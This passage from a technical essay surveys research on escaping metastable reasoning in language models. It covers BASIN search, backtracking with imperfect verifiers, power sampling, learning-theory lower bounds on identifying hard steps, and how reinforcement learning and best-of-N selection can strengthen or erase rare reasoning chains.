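*Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (Cheng, 2026) tested a related idea on real models. Its method, BASIN, keeps count of the strategies a search has already tried and makes the search less likely to return to them. A *reasoning basin* is a set of reasoning states that follow the same strategy, even if their wording differs.

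The search recognises basins differently for each task. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Two partial solutions share a basin if they use the same operations in the same order and leave the same numbers. For MuSR, a set of story puzzles that includes murder mysteries, a language model summarises the main argument of each attempt in one sentence. Attempts share a basin if they give the same answer and a second model classifies their summaries as supporting each other.

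The starting point is Tree of Thoughts, a search that keeps a few partial solutions, asks the model for several continuations of each, scores them, and keeps the best. BASIN changes only the score:

new score = old score − λ log(1 + visits)

"Visits" is the number of times the search has already selected that basin, and λ sets the penalty's strength. At the usual λ = 3, one earlier visit lowers a candidate's score by 2.1 points, and five lower it by 5.4. The search can still return to a basin it has already visited if a candidate's score is high enough.

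The penalty comes from metadynamics, a method for simulating molecules that Alessandro Laio and Michele Parrinello introduced in 2002. A simulated molecule can stay in one shape for a very long time, like the ball in the shallower well. Escape is ordinarily so slow because the simulation has no memory of where it has been. Metadynamics supplies that memory by adding a small energy penalty to the places the simulation has visited, which gradually fills the well until the ball rolls out.

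A flat penalty can also drive the search away from a good strategy. The quality-aware version, QA-BASIN, therefore multiplies the penalty by 1 − q, where q is the average quality of the basin's states on a scale from 0 to 1. A basin with q = 0.9 receives a tenth of the usual penalty.

| Task and model | Standard search | BASIN | QA-BASIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts** | | | |
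| Qwen3-27B | 43% | 65% | – |
| gpt-4o-mini | 66% | 72% | – |
| gpt-4 | 67% | 61% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70% | 68% | 75% |
| **MuSR, Tree of Thoughts** | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.3% | 67.0% | – |
| gpt-4o-mini | 60.7% | 62.0% | – |
| gpt-4 | 52.0% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| **Game of 24, Monte Carlo tree search** | | | |
| gpt-4o-mini | 46% | 42% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24% | 27% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 36% | 55% |
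| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 65% | 72% |

On the Game of 24, Qwen3-27B's 22-point gain is hard to dismiss, but most of the other differences are small for a test of 100 problems, including gpt-4o-mini's six-point gain and gpt-4's six-point loss. Cheng reports that BASIN raised gpt-4o-mini from 40% to 53% on a logic task from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. A later table shows the same model falling from 74% to 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, with no explanation of the difference.

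Monte Carlo tree search already balances promising branches against little-explored ones. BASIN's penalty pushes it further toward exploration, which may be why it hurt two of the four models. QA-BASIN improved all four, but from a weak baseline. Even with QA-BASIN, gpt-4o-mini reached 64% with Monte Carlo tree search, compared with 66% with ordinary Tree of Thoughts.

Two controls suggest that diversity alone doesn't explain the gains. With gpt-4o-mini on the Game of 24, BASIN reached 72%, compared with 64% for a method that only favours dissimilar candidates and at most 68% for raising the sampling temperature.

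It is less clear that BASIN works by moving the search away from a few overused strategies. Cheng measures concentration with an effective number of basins, which equals the actual number when visits are spread evenly. For gpt-4o-mini on the Game of 24, standard search already had 26.7 effective basins out of 27.4, so it was hardly concentrated. BASIN raised the figure to 27.3. With gpt-4, all three methods had about 27.7, although their accuracy ranged from 61% to 70%. Still, when Cheng divided gpt-4o-mini's problems into thirds by how concentrated the standard search had been, BASIN gained 21 points in the most concentrated third and lost 10 in the least concentrated.

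On MuSR, many errors came from choosing the wrong answer rather than from getting stuck. Standard search with gpt-oss-120b included the correct answer among its final candidates for 86.3% of problems but chose it for only 63.3%. Finding new strategies could directly help with the 13.7% of problems where no final candidate was correct, but this is a smaller group than the 23.0% where search found the correct answer and chose another.

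A poor quality signal can also make the search much less accurate. On MuSR with gpt-4, QA-BASIN reached 58.7% accuracy when another language model judged quality, but 33.7% when it used the search's own heuristic score. Standard search reached 52%. With the heuristic score, QA-BASIN visited 3.8 basins on average, compared with 7.3 when a language model judged quality. In a related test, the heuristic score was barely better than chance at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones. Such a poor signal can protect bad basins from the penalty, so the search keeps returning to them.

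Even with a reliable signal, BASIN does not test metastability, because its basins are not clusters. The definition of a basin does not require the model to mix quickly inside it or to leave it rarely. In the Game of 24, every move adds an operation and leads to a new basin, so a single attempt never stays in one for more than a step. The repetition arises when different branches of the search reach the same position.

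BASIN also leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. If Tree of Thoughts generated 25 random continuations per round in the ring, one of them would cross a link in only about 0.25% of rounds at ε = 0.001. BASIN could help the search keep such an exit once the model produced it, but it couldn't make the exit appear sooner. BASIN would help more if the chain could return to clusters it had already left. With two-way links, crossing the line of four clusters described earlier takes 60,000 steps on average, but a search that never went back would need only 30,000.

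### Backtracking

Going back can help a memoryless chain after a wrong exit, but not while it is still in the right cluster. In the earlier example with a cluster of mistaken thoughts, the chain took 20,000 steps on average to get from one right cluster to the next. If the search could recognise a mistake within 100 steps and go back, the average would fall to 10,100.

Recognising mistakes requires a scorer, and learned scorers are imperfect. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small scoring errors can accumulate. In one example, a text may contain the letters *a* and *b* in any order but not *c*. If the scorer rates every partial text ending in *a* 10% too high, a sampler that follows its scores writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is barely noticeable in a short text, but over 10,000 letters the expected number of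 *a*s is 5,238 instead of 5,000. The standard deviation is only about 50, so the sampler almost never produces a typical text.

In another example, the score for each choice arrives one step late. Every option looks equally good at the time of the choice, so the scores can't guide a sampler that only moves forward, but one that can erase its last choice can still use them. Hard steps in mathematics probably resemble this example more than the first, since the value of a new approach often becomes clear only after further work.

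Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a method that takes a random walk on the tree of partial texts. Each move either adds a piece of text or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores. They chose these probabilities so that finished texts appear with the right frequencies in the long run, even if the scores of unfinished texts are somewhat wrong. The scores of finished texts must still be right. VGB beat simpler samplers at generating balanced brackets and Python test cases, but these are much easier to score than a long proof.

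Models can also learn to write their backtracking into the chain of thought. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), Qin and Alvarez-Melis found that this worked better than parallel sampling on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24. They say it can do harm because training on fixed examples of search can teach a model an inefficient strategy, and because having to write out every step can discourage it from reasoning without words.

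### Markov chains over whole solutions

Some recent methods run a Markov chain whose states are entire solutions. The sampler can erase and rewrite text, so it can return to an earlier state. The Markov property holds exactly because the next proposal depends only on the current solution.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use such a chain to get better answers from a base model without training it. They aim to sample each solution with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the probability the model assigns to it and α is usually 4. This favours solutions that already have a high probability under the model.

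Sharpening the distribution over whole solutions differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose opening A leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the sharpened weights of whole solutions add up to 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so A is more likely. Lowering the temperature instead gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, which favours B even though each solution after B is only half as likely as the one after A.

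Karan and Du sample from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. They pick a random position in the current solution, have the model rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version. The chance of accepting it depends on how likely each version is, corrected for how likely the model is to propose each from the other. They build the solution in blocks of 192 tokens and try ten rewrites after adding each block, which takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

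With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5%. Lowering the temperature alone, which takes much less computation, achieved most of the gain, reaching 69.0%. When k was greater than 1, pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, was higher than after reinforcement learning.

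This chain can become metastable, much as the theory describes. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, consider a proof whose method is fixed near the beginning. If the choice comes at token 30 of 3,000, a random cut falls early enough to change it only 1% of the time. The other rewrites change details within the same method, so the chain moves freely among versions of one proof but rarely reaches a proof that uses a different method.

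Their remedy is to cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen sharply, since several continuations are plausible there. They prove that, in an idealised tree of solutions, the number of rewrites needed grows with the number of decisions in a solution, whereas with random cuts it can grow with the number of tokens. The theorem assumes that uncertainty rises at every decision and nowhere else. It also does not account for Karan and Du's blocks, which reduce the problem because early cuts are common while the text is short. For a solution of 3,072 tokens, Karan and Du's procedure would make about five cuts at or before token 30.

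In practice, rises in uncertainty are a rough guide. Resampling from the sharpest rises produced distinct final answers 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the smallest rises. The new cuts still gave higher accuracy than random ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used uncertainty to choose where to resample, and made sampling up to 12.6 times faster.

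Other methods avoid the slow chain. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial solutions in parallel and shifts effort to the better ones. It matched or beat Karan and Du's sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons and ran 7 to 40 times faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) also removes the repeated rewriting and reduces the delay more than tenfold. These results suggest that being unable to revisit an early choice is not the main obstacle on these fairly short benchmarks.

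Favouring likely solutions can also favour rare steps, if a rare step makes the text after it more predictable. Suppose a new idea has a probability of 0.001, and the 100 tokens after it have a probability of 0.99 each instead of 0.9. The more predictable text multiplies the solution's probability by almost 14,000, which outweighs the factor of 1,000 lost on the idea. The sharpened distribution would then strongly favour the solution with the new idea.

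The sampler still has to propose the rare step. Karan and Du generate their rewrites at a low temperature, which makes unlikely steps much less likely. At the ring's exit state, the chance of taking the link would fall from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. Cutting where the model is uncertain would not help, because a link this improbable adds only about 0.2% to the uncertainty at the exit state. These samplers are good at revisiting choices between steps that already have substantial probability, which a hard step does not.

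## Why looking only nearby is not enough

The sparse-edge search has to map a whole cluster before it can identify an exit. Inspecting only the chain of thought the model has already written and the steps available close to it would take less computation. But Kim and colleagues prove that this restriction can prevent a learner trained by gradient descent from identifying the hard steps.

The proof uses the computation task mentioned earlier because a reasoner can find a path to the answer without knowing which of its steps mattered. Kim and colleagues call it the logic task and compare it to asking a model what the key ideas of its own proof are, or what would happen if one step were different.

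### The logic task

In the simplest version, each hard step either flips or keeps a running true/false value, and easy steps leave it unchanged. The reasoner must give a valid path to the target and report the final value.

The reasoner also receives a table that lists a random operation for every pair of states, whether the step between them is easy or hard. The entries for easy steps are decoys, so the reasoner has to identify and ignore them.

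Here is a seven-step route through the ring of clusters, from cluster 1 to the answer in cluster 4. The value starts as true.

| Step | Kind | Listed operation | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | Flip | True |
| 2 | Hard (cluster 1 to 2) | Flip | False |
| 3 | Easy | Keep | False |
| 4 | Hard (cluster 2 to 3) | Keep | False |
| 5 | Easy | Keep | False |
| 6 | Hard (cluster 3 to 4) | Flip | True |
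| 7 | Easy | Keep | True |

The correct report is "true". Applying all seven operations would give three flips and the answer "false". The first link is step 2, and a reasoner that picks step 3 instead would also answer "false". Over all possible tables, a reasoner that makes this one mistake is right exactly half the time, so identifying only two of the three links is no better than guessing.

The general version allows any finite group of operations, meaning that every operation can be undone and any two combine into an operation in the group. A final rule converts the value into +1 or −1, and both are equally likely when the operations are random.

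### Four levels of access

Kim and colleagues divide the reasoner into two components. A pretrained component has exact access to the transition kernel and supplies a valid path for any task. A trainable component must compute the final value. The theorem concerns how much of the kernel the trainable component can use.

| Access | What the trainable component receives | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| None | Start, target and table of operations | Exponential in K |
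| Path only | The same, plus the path | Exponential in K |
| Local neighbourhood | The same, plus all states within a fixed number of steps of the path, with their transition probabilities | Exponential in K |
| Whole graph | Every state and every transition probability | 1 |

The last column gives the *statistical query dimension with access*, a measure of difficulty that Kim and colleagues introduce. It extends a model of learning that Michael Kearns proposed in the 1990s. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) explains that a learner in Kearns's model chooses a function of an example and its label, then receives that function's average over all examples, to within some tolerance τ, instead of seeing individual examples. Gradient descent is similar because a gradient is also an average over examples. Estimating one such average to within τ takes on the order of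 1/τ² random examples.

This kind of learning is hard when there are many possible rules and their answers are uncorrelated. Any one average can then depend noticeably on only a few of the rules, so each query eliminates few candidates. The ordinary statistical query dimension is the size of the largest family of nearly uncorrelated rules. The version with access also requires all the graphs in the family to look identical to the learner:

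SDA_τ(P; I) = max { |P′| : |⟨h_p, h_q⟩| ≤ τ and I_p = I_q for all p ≠ q in P′ }

P is the set of possible kernels, and P′ is a family chosen from it. The rule h_p gives the right answers under kernel p, and ⟨h_p, h_q⟩ is the average product of two rules' answers over all tasks and tables. The learner receives information I_p about p. Kim and colleagues set τ to 0, so the rules must be uncorrelated. If the learner receives the whole graph, no two kernels give it the same information, so the family can have only one member.

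### What follows for training

Suppose training minimises the squared error. Since the correct answers are +1 and −1, a model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. Let D be the dimension, let ‖∇f‖ be the size of the gradient of the model's output, and let

δ = (4‖∇f‖² / D)^(1/3)

If every gradient of the loss can be wrong by up to δ, an algorithm that uses n gradients ends with an expected loss of at least 1 − 1/D, with probability at least 1 − nδ. The argument has four steps:

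1. The gradient of the loss depends on the true kernel only through the correlation between ∇f and the right answers.
2. Because the D rules are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with ∇f add up to at most ‖∇f‖². The average is therefore at most ‖∇f‖²/D.
3. The variance of the gradient across the D kernels is then at most 4‖∇f‖²/D, which equals δ³. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gradient for a randomly chosen kernel differs from the average gradient by δ or more with probability at most δ.
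4. In all other cases, an error smaller than δ can replace the true gradient with the average one, which is the same whichever kernel is the true one.

For example, if D is 10¹² and 4‖∇f‖² is 1, δ is 0.0001. After 1,000 gradients, there is at least a 90% chance that the model has learned nothing about which kernel is the true one.

When the learner can access only a local neighbourhood, D grows exponentially with K, so even errors that shrink exponentially with K are enough to prevent learning. If the number and size of the gradients grow only polynomially, the loss almost certainly stays within an exponentially small distance of 1.

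With the whole graph, D is 1 and the theorem's lower bound on the loss is 0. The theorem then no longer rules out a low loss, but it doesn't show that the task is easy. Kim and colleagues argue separately that search recovers the hard steps, and that the reasoner then only has to combine their operations.

### Two graphs that look the same nearby

Two graphs each have two groups of states, left and right, with an improbable step from state x on the left to state y on the right. Every state in both groups starts a chain of three likely steps that leads away from the path. The graphs differ only in where these chains end.

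In one graph, the left and right chains end in different places, so the step from x to y is the only way across and is a hard step. In the other graph, all the chains end in the same place. The process can move quickly from left to right by the longer route through that place, so the two groups form a single cluster and the step from x to y is an unlikely shortcut.

A learner that can look only two steps from the path receives the same states, links and probabilities in both graphs. But the operation listed for x to y counts only in the graph where that step is hard, and is a decoy in the graph where it is a shortcut. In mathematics, the shortcut might be an odd rearrangement that a model rarely writes but whose result it could also reach by routine algebra, while the hard step might be an equally rare idea that routine algebra never produces.

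Each repetition of this pattern multiplies the number of possible graphs by five. For example, a line of 51 groups has 50 improbable steps between them, and these steps can be divided into ten blocks of five. In each block, exactly one step is hard and the other four have a way round. This gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, graphs that look identical near the path. If every task runs from one end of the line to the other, the right answers in any two of these graphs are uncorrelated.

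This is a modified version of the construction by Kim and colleagues, who choose the hard steps from anywhere along the line and join all the chains from a group at a single state. Their version appears to conflict with Assumption 1, because if two groups can mix only through one state, the process either spends much more time there than in other states or rarely crosses between them. Joining the chains through many well-connected states should fix this, and choosing one hard step per block keeps the cluster sizes comparable.

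Simpler constructions are enough for the weaker kinds of access. Kim and colleagues replace each link with a short chain of steps, one of which is improbable, when the learner receives only the path. The path is the same whichever step is improbable. They only need to change which states in each cluster are the exits when the learner has no access.

The construction for no access works from any graph that meets the assumptions, but the one for local search needs specially built graphs. In the ring, every state leads directly to all the others in its cluster, so looking one step away from the seven-step route would reveal all four clusters. The theorem therefore shows that local information may not be enough, though in some graphs it is.

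### What the proof assumes

The listed operations are random and independent, so they don't reveal which steps are hard. If the table listed "keep" for every easy step, a reasoner could apply all the operations and get the right answer. In a real proof, however, applying a theorem usually looks different from rearranging terms, so the wording may reveal which steps are hard.

Every path for every task must contain at least on the order of K hard steps, which is stricter than the average requirement in Assumption 3. If a path had only one hard step, its listed operation would be the only one correlated with the answer, and a learner could find it by checking each step in turn. Kim and colleagues can relax the requirement to the order of log K if the clusters have at least on the order of K states. The dimension then grows faster than any power of K, but not exponentially.

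The neighbourhood's radius stays fixed as the graph grows, and the proof uses chains that extend beyond it. In the example, looking three steps from the path instead of two would show whether the chains meet. A slightly wider local search would be enough for any one such family of graphs. Kim and colleagues conclude that the task requires global search, but a better interpretation is that no single radius works for all graphs.

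The learner receives only gradients with small errors, and the proof allows these errors to be the worst possible ones. The proof does not cover a learner that works directly with individual examples.

### Learning from individual examples

With true and false values, the final answer depends on whether the hard steps include an even or odd number of flips. This makes the logic task a version of parity, a standard problem in learning theory. Let sᵢ be 1 if step i is hard and 0 if it is easy, and let xᵢ be 1 if the table lists a flip for it. On the seven-step route, the value changes overall exactly when

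s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₇x₇ is odd

Each solved example gives one equation for the unknowns s₁ to s₇. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations by subtracting one from another, finds them after 8.6 random examples on average. The method needs no information about the graph beyond the route.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes how large this gap can be when the task is to find which k of n positions determine a parity. About k log n examples contain enough information to identify the positions, but a statistical query algorithm can do little better than try every possible set. For 10 positions out of 100, there are about 17 trillion sets, though 44 yes-or-no answers could in principle distinguish them all.

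Gaussian elimination fails if even a small share of the answers are wrong, because errors spread through the equations. According to Reyzin, the best general method for noisy parities takes time of order 2^(n/log n), and researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists. The loophole may therefore be of little use for real training data, which contain mistakes.

### The locality barrier

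Kim and colleagues relate their result to the *globality barrier*, which Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* and originally called the locality barrier. In that paper's main example, a transformer receives the links of a graph whose 2n points form either one cycle or two cycles of length n, and it must decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the model must combine at least n of them to do better than chance. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

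Abbe and colleagues define the *globality degree* as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the count of each token, carry non-negligible information about the answer. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance exactly when this number stays constant as the input grows. They prove that learning fails on a three-cycle variant of the cycle task, again when gradients have limited precision or added noise.

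The logic task is hard for a similar reason. On a route with ten hard steps, any nine of the listed operations carry no information about the answer. But in the cycle task, the transformer starts untrained and receives the whole graph as input, whereas the logic task limits access to what a pretrained component has learned. Kim and colleagues do not establish exactly how the two are related.

The conjecture may need refinement. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that the parity of *all* the input bits has a low globality degree, because the number of ones determines the parity. The conjecture therefore classes this problem as easy, which differs from what the paper's bounds predict.

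A chain of thought can overcome the barrier, but Abbe and colleagues find that training must show the model useful intermediate results, not just give it space for intermediate text. For parity, these can be the running results after each bit, since each depends on only the previous result and one new bit.

The same help would make the logic task easy. Suppose the training examples showed the running value after every step. A listed flip that left the value unchanged would have to belong to an easy step, and one that changed the value would have to belong to a hard step. Each example would therefore classify about half the steps on its route. The difficulty described by the theorem arises only when the learner receives just the final value.

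### Finding the path

The theorem assumes that the pretrained component supplies the path, however long it took to find. *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to find a path when only part of the graph is known. Its algorithm starts with that part and can request a random neighbour of any point in the full graph.

In one example, the algorithm knows two star-shaped halves of a graph with n points but not the single link that joins them. Finding a path across takes on the order of n queries, even though the path has at most five links. If the known part consists of small random fragments, the search takes at least on the order of √n queries. Once the algorithm knows enough random links to join most of the fragments, it needs only a constant number of queries on average. The lower bounds apply to any algorithm, whether or not it uses gradients.

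For a model that learns from its own failed attempts, the location of the information matters as much as the amount. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses a model that tries a problem repeatedly, marks one step of each failed attempt as wrong and becomes less likely to take that step again. If it must eliminate every mistake in the second half of an n-step solution before it can mark any in the first half, its chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve during the first 2^(n/2) attempts. For 40 steps, that is about a million attempts.

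If the model can instead identify the earliest mistake with some minimum probability after encountering it a few times, the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. This doesn't require information about the whole graph. But to identify the earliest mistake, the model must determine that no correct solution continues from that point, and local information may not be enough for that.

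### What the weights may already hold

In Kim and colleagues' setup, the pretrained component already encodes the whole graph. The task is hard only because the trainable component can't use most of that information. An ordinary language model isn't divided this way, since training adjusts the same weights that store what the model learned before.

Those weights may contain more than a list of local links. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a fixed graph in which many long branches start from one root. The models learned every link separately and complete paths to some of the branch ends. They could then produce paths to other ends, even in very large graphs. Points that were close together in the graph were also close together in the models' internal representations, even if they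 had never appeared together in training.

In the simplest version of this geometry, the coordinates come from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. For a metastable graph, these eigenvectors are nearly constant within a cluster and differ between clusters. The two ends of a hard step would then be far apart and those of an unlikely shortcut close together, so a model with this kind of memory could distinguish hard steps from unlikely shortcuts without a search. So far, the evidence comes from artificial graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that results on similar reasoning in natural language are mixed.

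### Adding easier examples

Requiring many hard steps in every task also excludes the easy problems from which a model could learn one link at a time. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that alternates k rearrangements given in the input with k hidden ones that the model must learn. If all the examples are full length, a statistical query learner needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with k. If the data also include shorter versions, gradient descent can learn the task from a polynomial number of examples, whether the short ones come first or all lengths are mixed together.

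The equivalent in the ring would be to include tasks that cross only one link. Real training data contain many short problems, which weakens the case for expecting an exponential barrier in practice.

A similar condition applies when reinforcement learning rewards only a model's final answers. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that a simplified transformer can learn to follow a graph one point at a time if simple examples make up a large enough share of its training data. As that share approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible.

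## Reinforcement learning: strengthening or erasing rare steps

Once a search has recorded hard steps, reinforcement learning can train the base model to take them. Kim and colleagues prove that this makes hard steps far more likely. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025, accepted by an ICML workshop in 2026), Bu, Huang and colleagues also assume that easy steps are likely and hard steps unlikely, but they prove that reinforcement learning can make hard steps nearly disappear. The two results are compatible because the teams reward different things and make different assumptions about which chains of thought are correct.

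### How PPO-Clip strengthens a link

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far a round of training can move a model. Kim and colleagues use a version called PPO-Clip after each round of their search. It gives every sampled step from a state x to a state y an *advantage* A(x, y), which normally measures how much better the step is than the average choice at x. Here the advantage is 1 if the search has just recorded the step as hard, and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises the average, over steps sampled from the base model, of

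min{p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x), c} · A(x, y)

The ratio measures how much more likely the step has become, and c is the clip. A recorded step appears in the samples in proportion to p_old(y|x), so its contribution to the average is proportional to the smaller of p_new(y|x) and c · p_old(y|x). Raising the step's probability therefore increases the average only until the probability reaches c times its original value. In the ring of clusters, training with a clip of 10 would raise the probability of each link from 0.001 to 0.01.

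To finish at the largest ε that the hitting-time theorem covers, c must be close to that value divided by the original ε. Clips used in practice are much tighter. For example, Hu and colleagues trained their sliding-puzzle model with a clip of 1.2. With that clip, a tenfold increase takes 13 rounds, each starting from the result of the last.

Kim and colleagues instead keep the original base model as p_old throughout, so a link's probability stops changing once it reaches the clipping limit. The search usually enters each cluster several times, and if p_old were updated along the way, each visit would multiply the same link's probability again.

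The update is also simplified to use only the sign of each gradient. The table entry for a recorded link goes up by a fixed amount, and the entries for all other steps from the same state go down by that amount. The easy steps therefore keep their relative probabilities, and the trained table looks like the original one with a larger ε. Each update multiplies the odds of the link by a constant, so the number of updates grows only logarithmically with the desired increase. Training brings ε almost exactly to the theorem's limit, with a probability of failure that falls roughly as 1/K.

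### A small change with a large effect

At each of the ring's four exit states, a tenfold increase in ε lowers the probability of each of the ten easy steps from 0.0999 to 0.099. This moves 0.9% of the probability at those states and none at the other 36. In general, the probability moved at any state is small even compared with 1/M, because the upper limit on ε is also small compared with 1/M. Kim and colleagues conclude that training mostly preserves the base model's original abilities.

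The change is small for a single step, but over 10,000 steps it raises the share of runs that reach cluster 4 from 8% to 99.7%. If some of the recorded links were errors, long chains of thought would also make those errors far more often, even though no single step would look very different.

After training, the expected time to an answer is of order KM², up to logarithmic factors. This follows from substituting the largest permitted ε, roughly 1/M, into KM/ε. One factor of M is the time to reach an exit state, which this training doesn't shorten, and the other comes from the limit on ε. In the ring, where M = 10, setting ε = 1/M would give ε = 0.1 and a dwell time of about 100 steps.

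Only the theorem requires that limit. If the ring's exit states always took their links, a run would leave each cluster after 11 steps on average. Training beyond the limit could therefore still help, although the clusters would no longer be metastable and the proof would not apply.

### A tree with no way back

Bu and colleagues arrange thought states in L layers, with every step leading from one layer to the next. They call this a *tree-structured Markov chain*, although different branches can share states. From each state, the chain can move to some likely successors, with a probability of order 1/M each, and to some unlikely ones, with a probability far below 1/M², where M is the largest number of likely successors of any state. A chain of thought is hard if it includes at least one unlikely step, and easy otherwise.

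No state recurs in the tree, so a run never dwells. A run that misses a link in the ring can try again when it next visits the exit state, but a run that misses the hard step in the tree moves on to a different line of reasoning and gets no second chance. Training can change how often the model follows each path in the tree, but it can't shorten a hitting time because there isn't one.

Bu and colleagues call a chain *valid* for a task if it solves some of the task's questions, and *correct* for a question if it solves that question. In a task of comparing decimal numbers, reading from left to right is enough to decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but deciding whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0 requires calculation. Both methods are valid for the task, but only calculation is correct for the second question.

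The crucial assumption is that a valid chain's chance of being correct for a random question is proportional to the model's chance of producing that chain. Common chains therefore solve most questions, and rare chains solve the rest.

### Why rare chains lose

The reward is now 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of a step is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward before choosing.

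Suppose a model takes an easy step with probability 0.9 and a hard step with probability 0.1. Each step leads to one valid chain, and exactly one of the two chains is correct for each question. By the proportionality assumption, the easy chain is correct for 90% of questions and the hard one for 10%. The expected reward before the model chooses a step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The easy step's advantage is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08, and the hard step's is 0.10 − 0.82 = −0.72. Training therefore makes the hard step less likely, although it is the only way to solve a tenth of the questions.

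As the hard step disappears, accuracy on a single attempt rises from 82% to 90%. But with 50 attempts per question, the original model solves 99.9% of the questions at least once, while the trained model still solves only 90%.

Bu and colleagues prove that the same gap exists wherever an easy and a hard valid chain diverge. Each update lowers the probability of the hard step relative to the easy one, and after enough updates the probability of every valid hard chain falls below any chosen threshold. The theorem covers several common methods, including PPO and GRPO. GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scores each attempt against the average of its group. The theorem assumes exact average gradients and no penalty for moving away from the base model. The number of updates it requires grows as M^L, so it describes the end point of very long training.

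The first of two proposed remedies is to stop training on cases the model already handles well, so that the remaining signal comes from hard chains. In the formal version, training ignores any chain whose probability is already close to 1/M, and every valid chain ends up with at least about that probability. The practical version discards questions the model gets right on every attempt.

The other remedy is a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. In the best policy, each step's probability is then its original probability multiplied by an exponential of the step's advantage. The multiplication can shrink the probability of a hard step but not reduce it to zero.

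### What the simulation shows

Bu and colleagues simulated a tree with four layers of two states each and trained it on one of two tasks. Each row of the table gives the percentage of generated chains of each kind.

| Method | Easy valid chains | Hard valid chains | Invalid chains | Valid chains on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.67 | 8.07 | 70.27 | 21.13 |
| REINFORCE | 94.33 | 3.43 | 2.23 | 2.39 |
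| PPO | 91.82 | 5.40 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Rejecting easy cases | 49.62 | 17.42 | 32.97 | 32.90 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 46.47 | 16.27 | 37.27 | 55.86 |

REINFORCE, the simplest of the methods, directly raises the probability of successful attempts. It cut the share of hard valid chains by more than half and nearly eliminated valid chains on the other task, which shares states with the first. Both remedies roughly doubled the share of hard valid chains.

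That doubling may be an artefact. The path probabilities listed for the same simulation put hard valid chains at 15.4% before training, about twice the base figure in the table. The table's base figures for easy valid chains and for valid chains on the other task are also about half what the listed probabilities imply. If 15.4% is the right starting point, the two remedies preserved hard chains without making them much more common.

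With these remedies, however, a third or more of the chains are invalid. Multiplying the shares by how often each path is correct gives a single-attempt accuracy of about 69% for REINFORCE, 38% for rejecting easy cases and 36% for the KL penalty. The remedies would suit a user who can make many attempts and has a way to check them.

### Choosing among samples with a reward model

Selecting among a model's answers instead of training it does not necessarily protect rare chains either. In best-of-N selection, the model produces N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Bu and colleagues assume that the score is the chain's average correctness over all questions in the task. An easy chain then always scores higher than a hard one, even on a question that only the hard one solves.

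More samples make this worse. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a single sample solves one of the hard questions 10% of the time. With two samples, the reward model picks the hard chain only if both samples contain it, so the chance falls to 1%. By the theorem, the failure rate on such questions approaches 100% as N grows. Failure requires far fewer samples when the reward model chooses at every step, because including an easy next step takes only on the order of M candidates, while including a complete easy chain can take up to about M^(L−1).

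The simulation supports the theorem for selection at every step, which reduced hard valid chains from the base model's 8.07% to 0.87%. Selection among 15 complete chains had little effect, producing 7.30% hard valid chains and slightly fewer easy ones than the base model. Bu and colleagues nevertheless describe both methods as favouring easy chains too strongly.

An alternative to always taking the highest-scoring chain is to sample chains in proportion to p(chain) · exp(λ · score), where p is the base model's probability. Generating such chains one step at a time requires knowing how good the possible endings are from each state. Let h(x) be the average of exp(λ · score) over the base model's continuations from state x. Multiplying the base model's probability of each step from x to y by h(y)/h(x) gives chains exactly the desired distribution, because the intermediate factors cancel. With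 a moderate λ, hard chains keep some probability.

### Where the two results part

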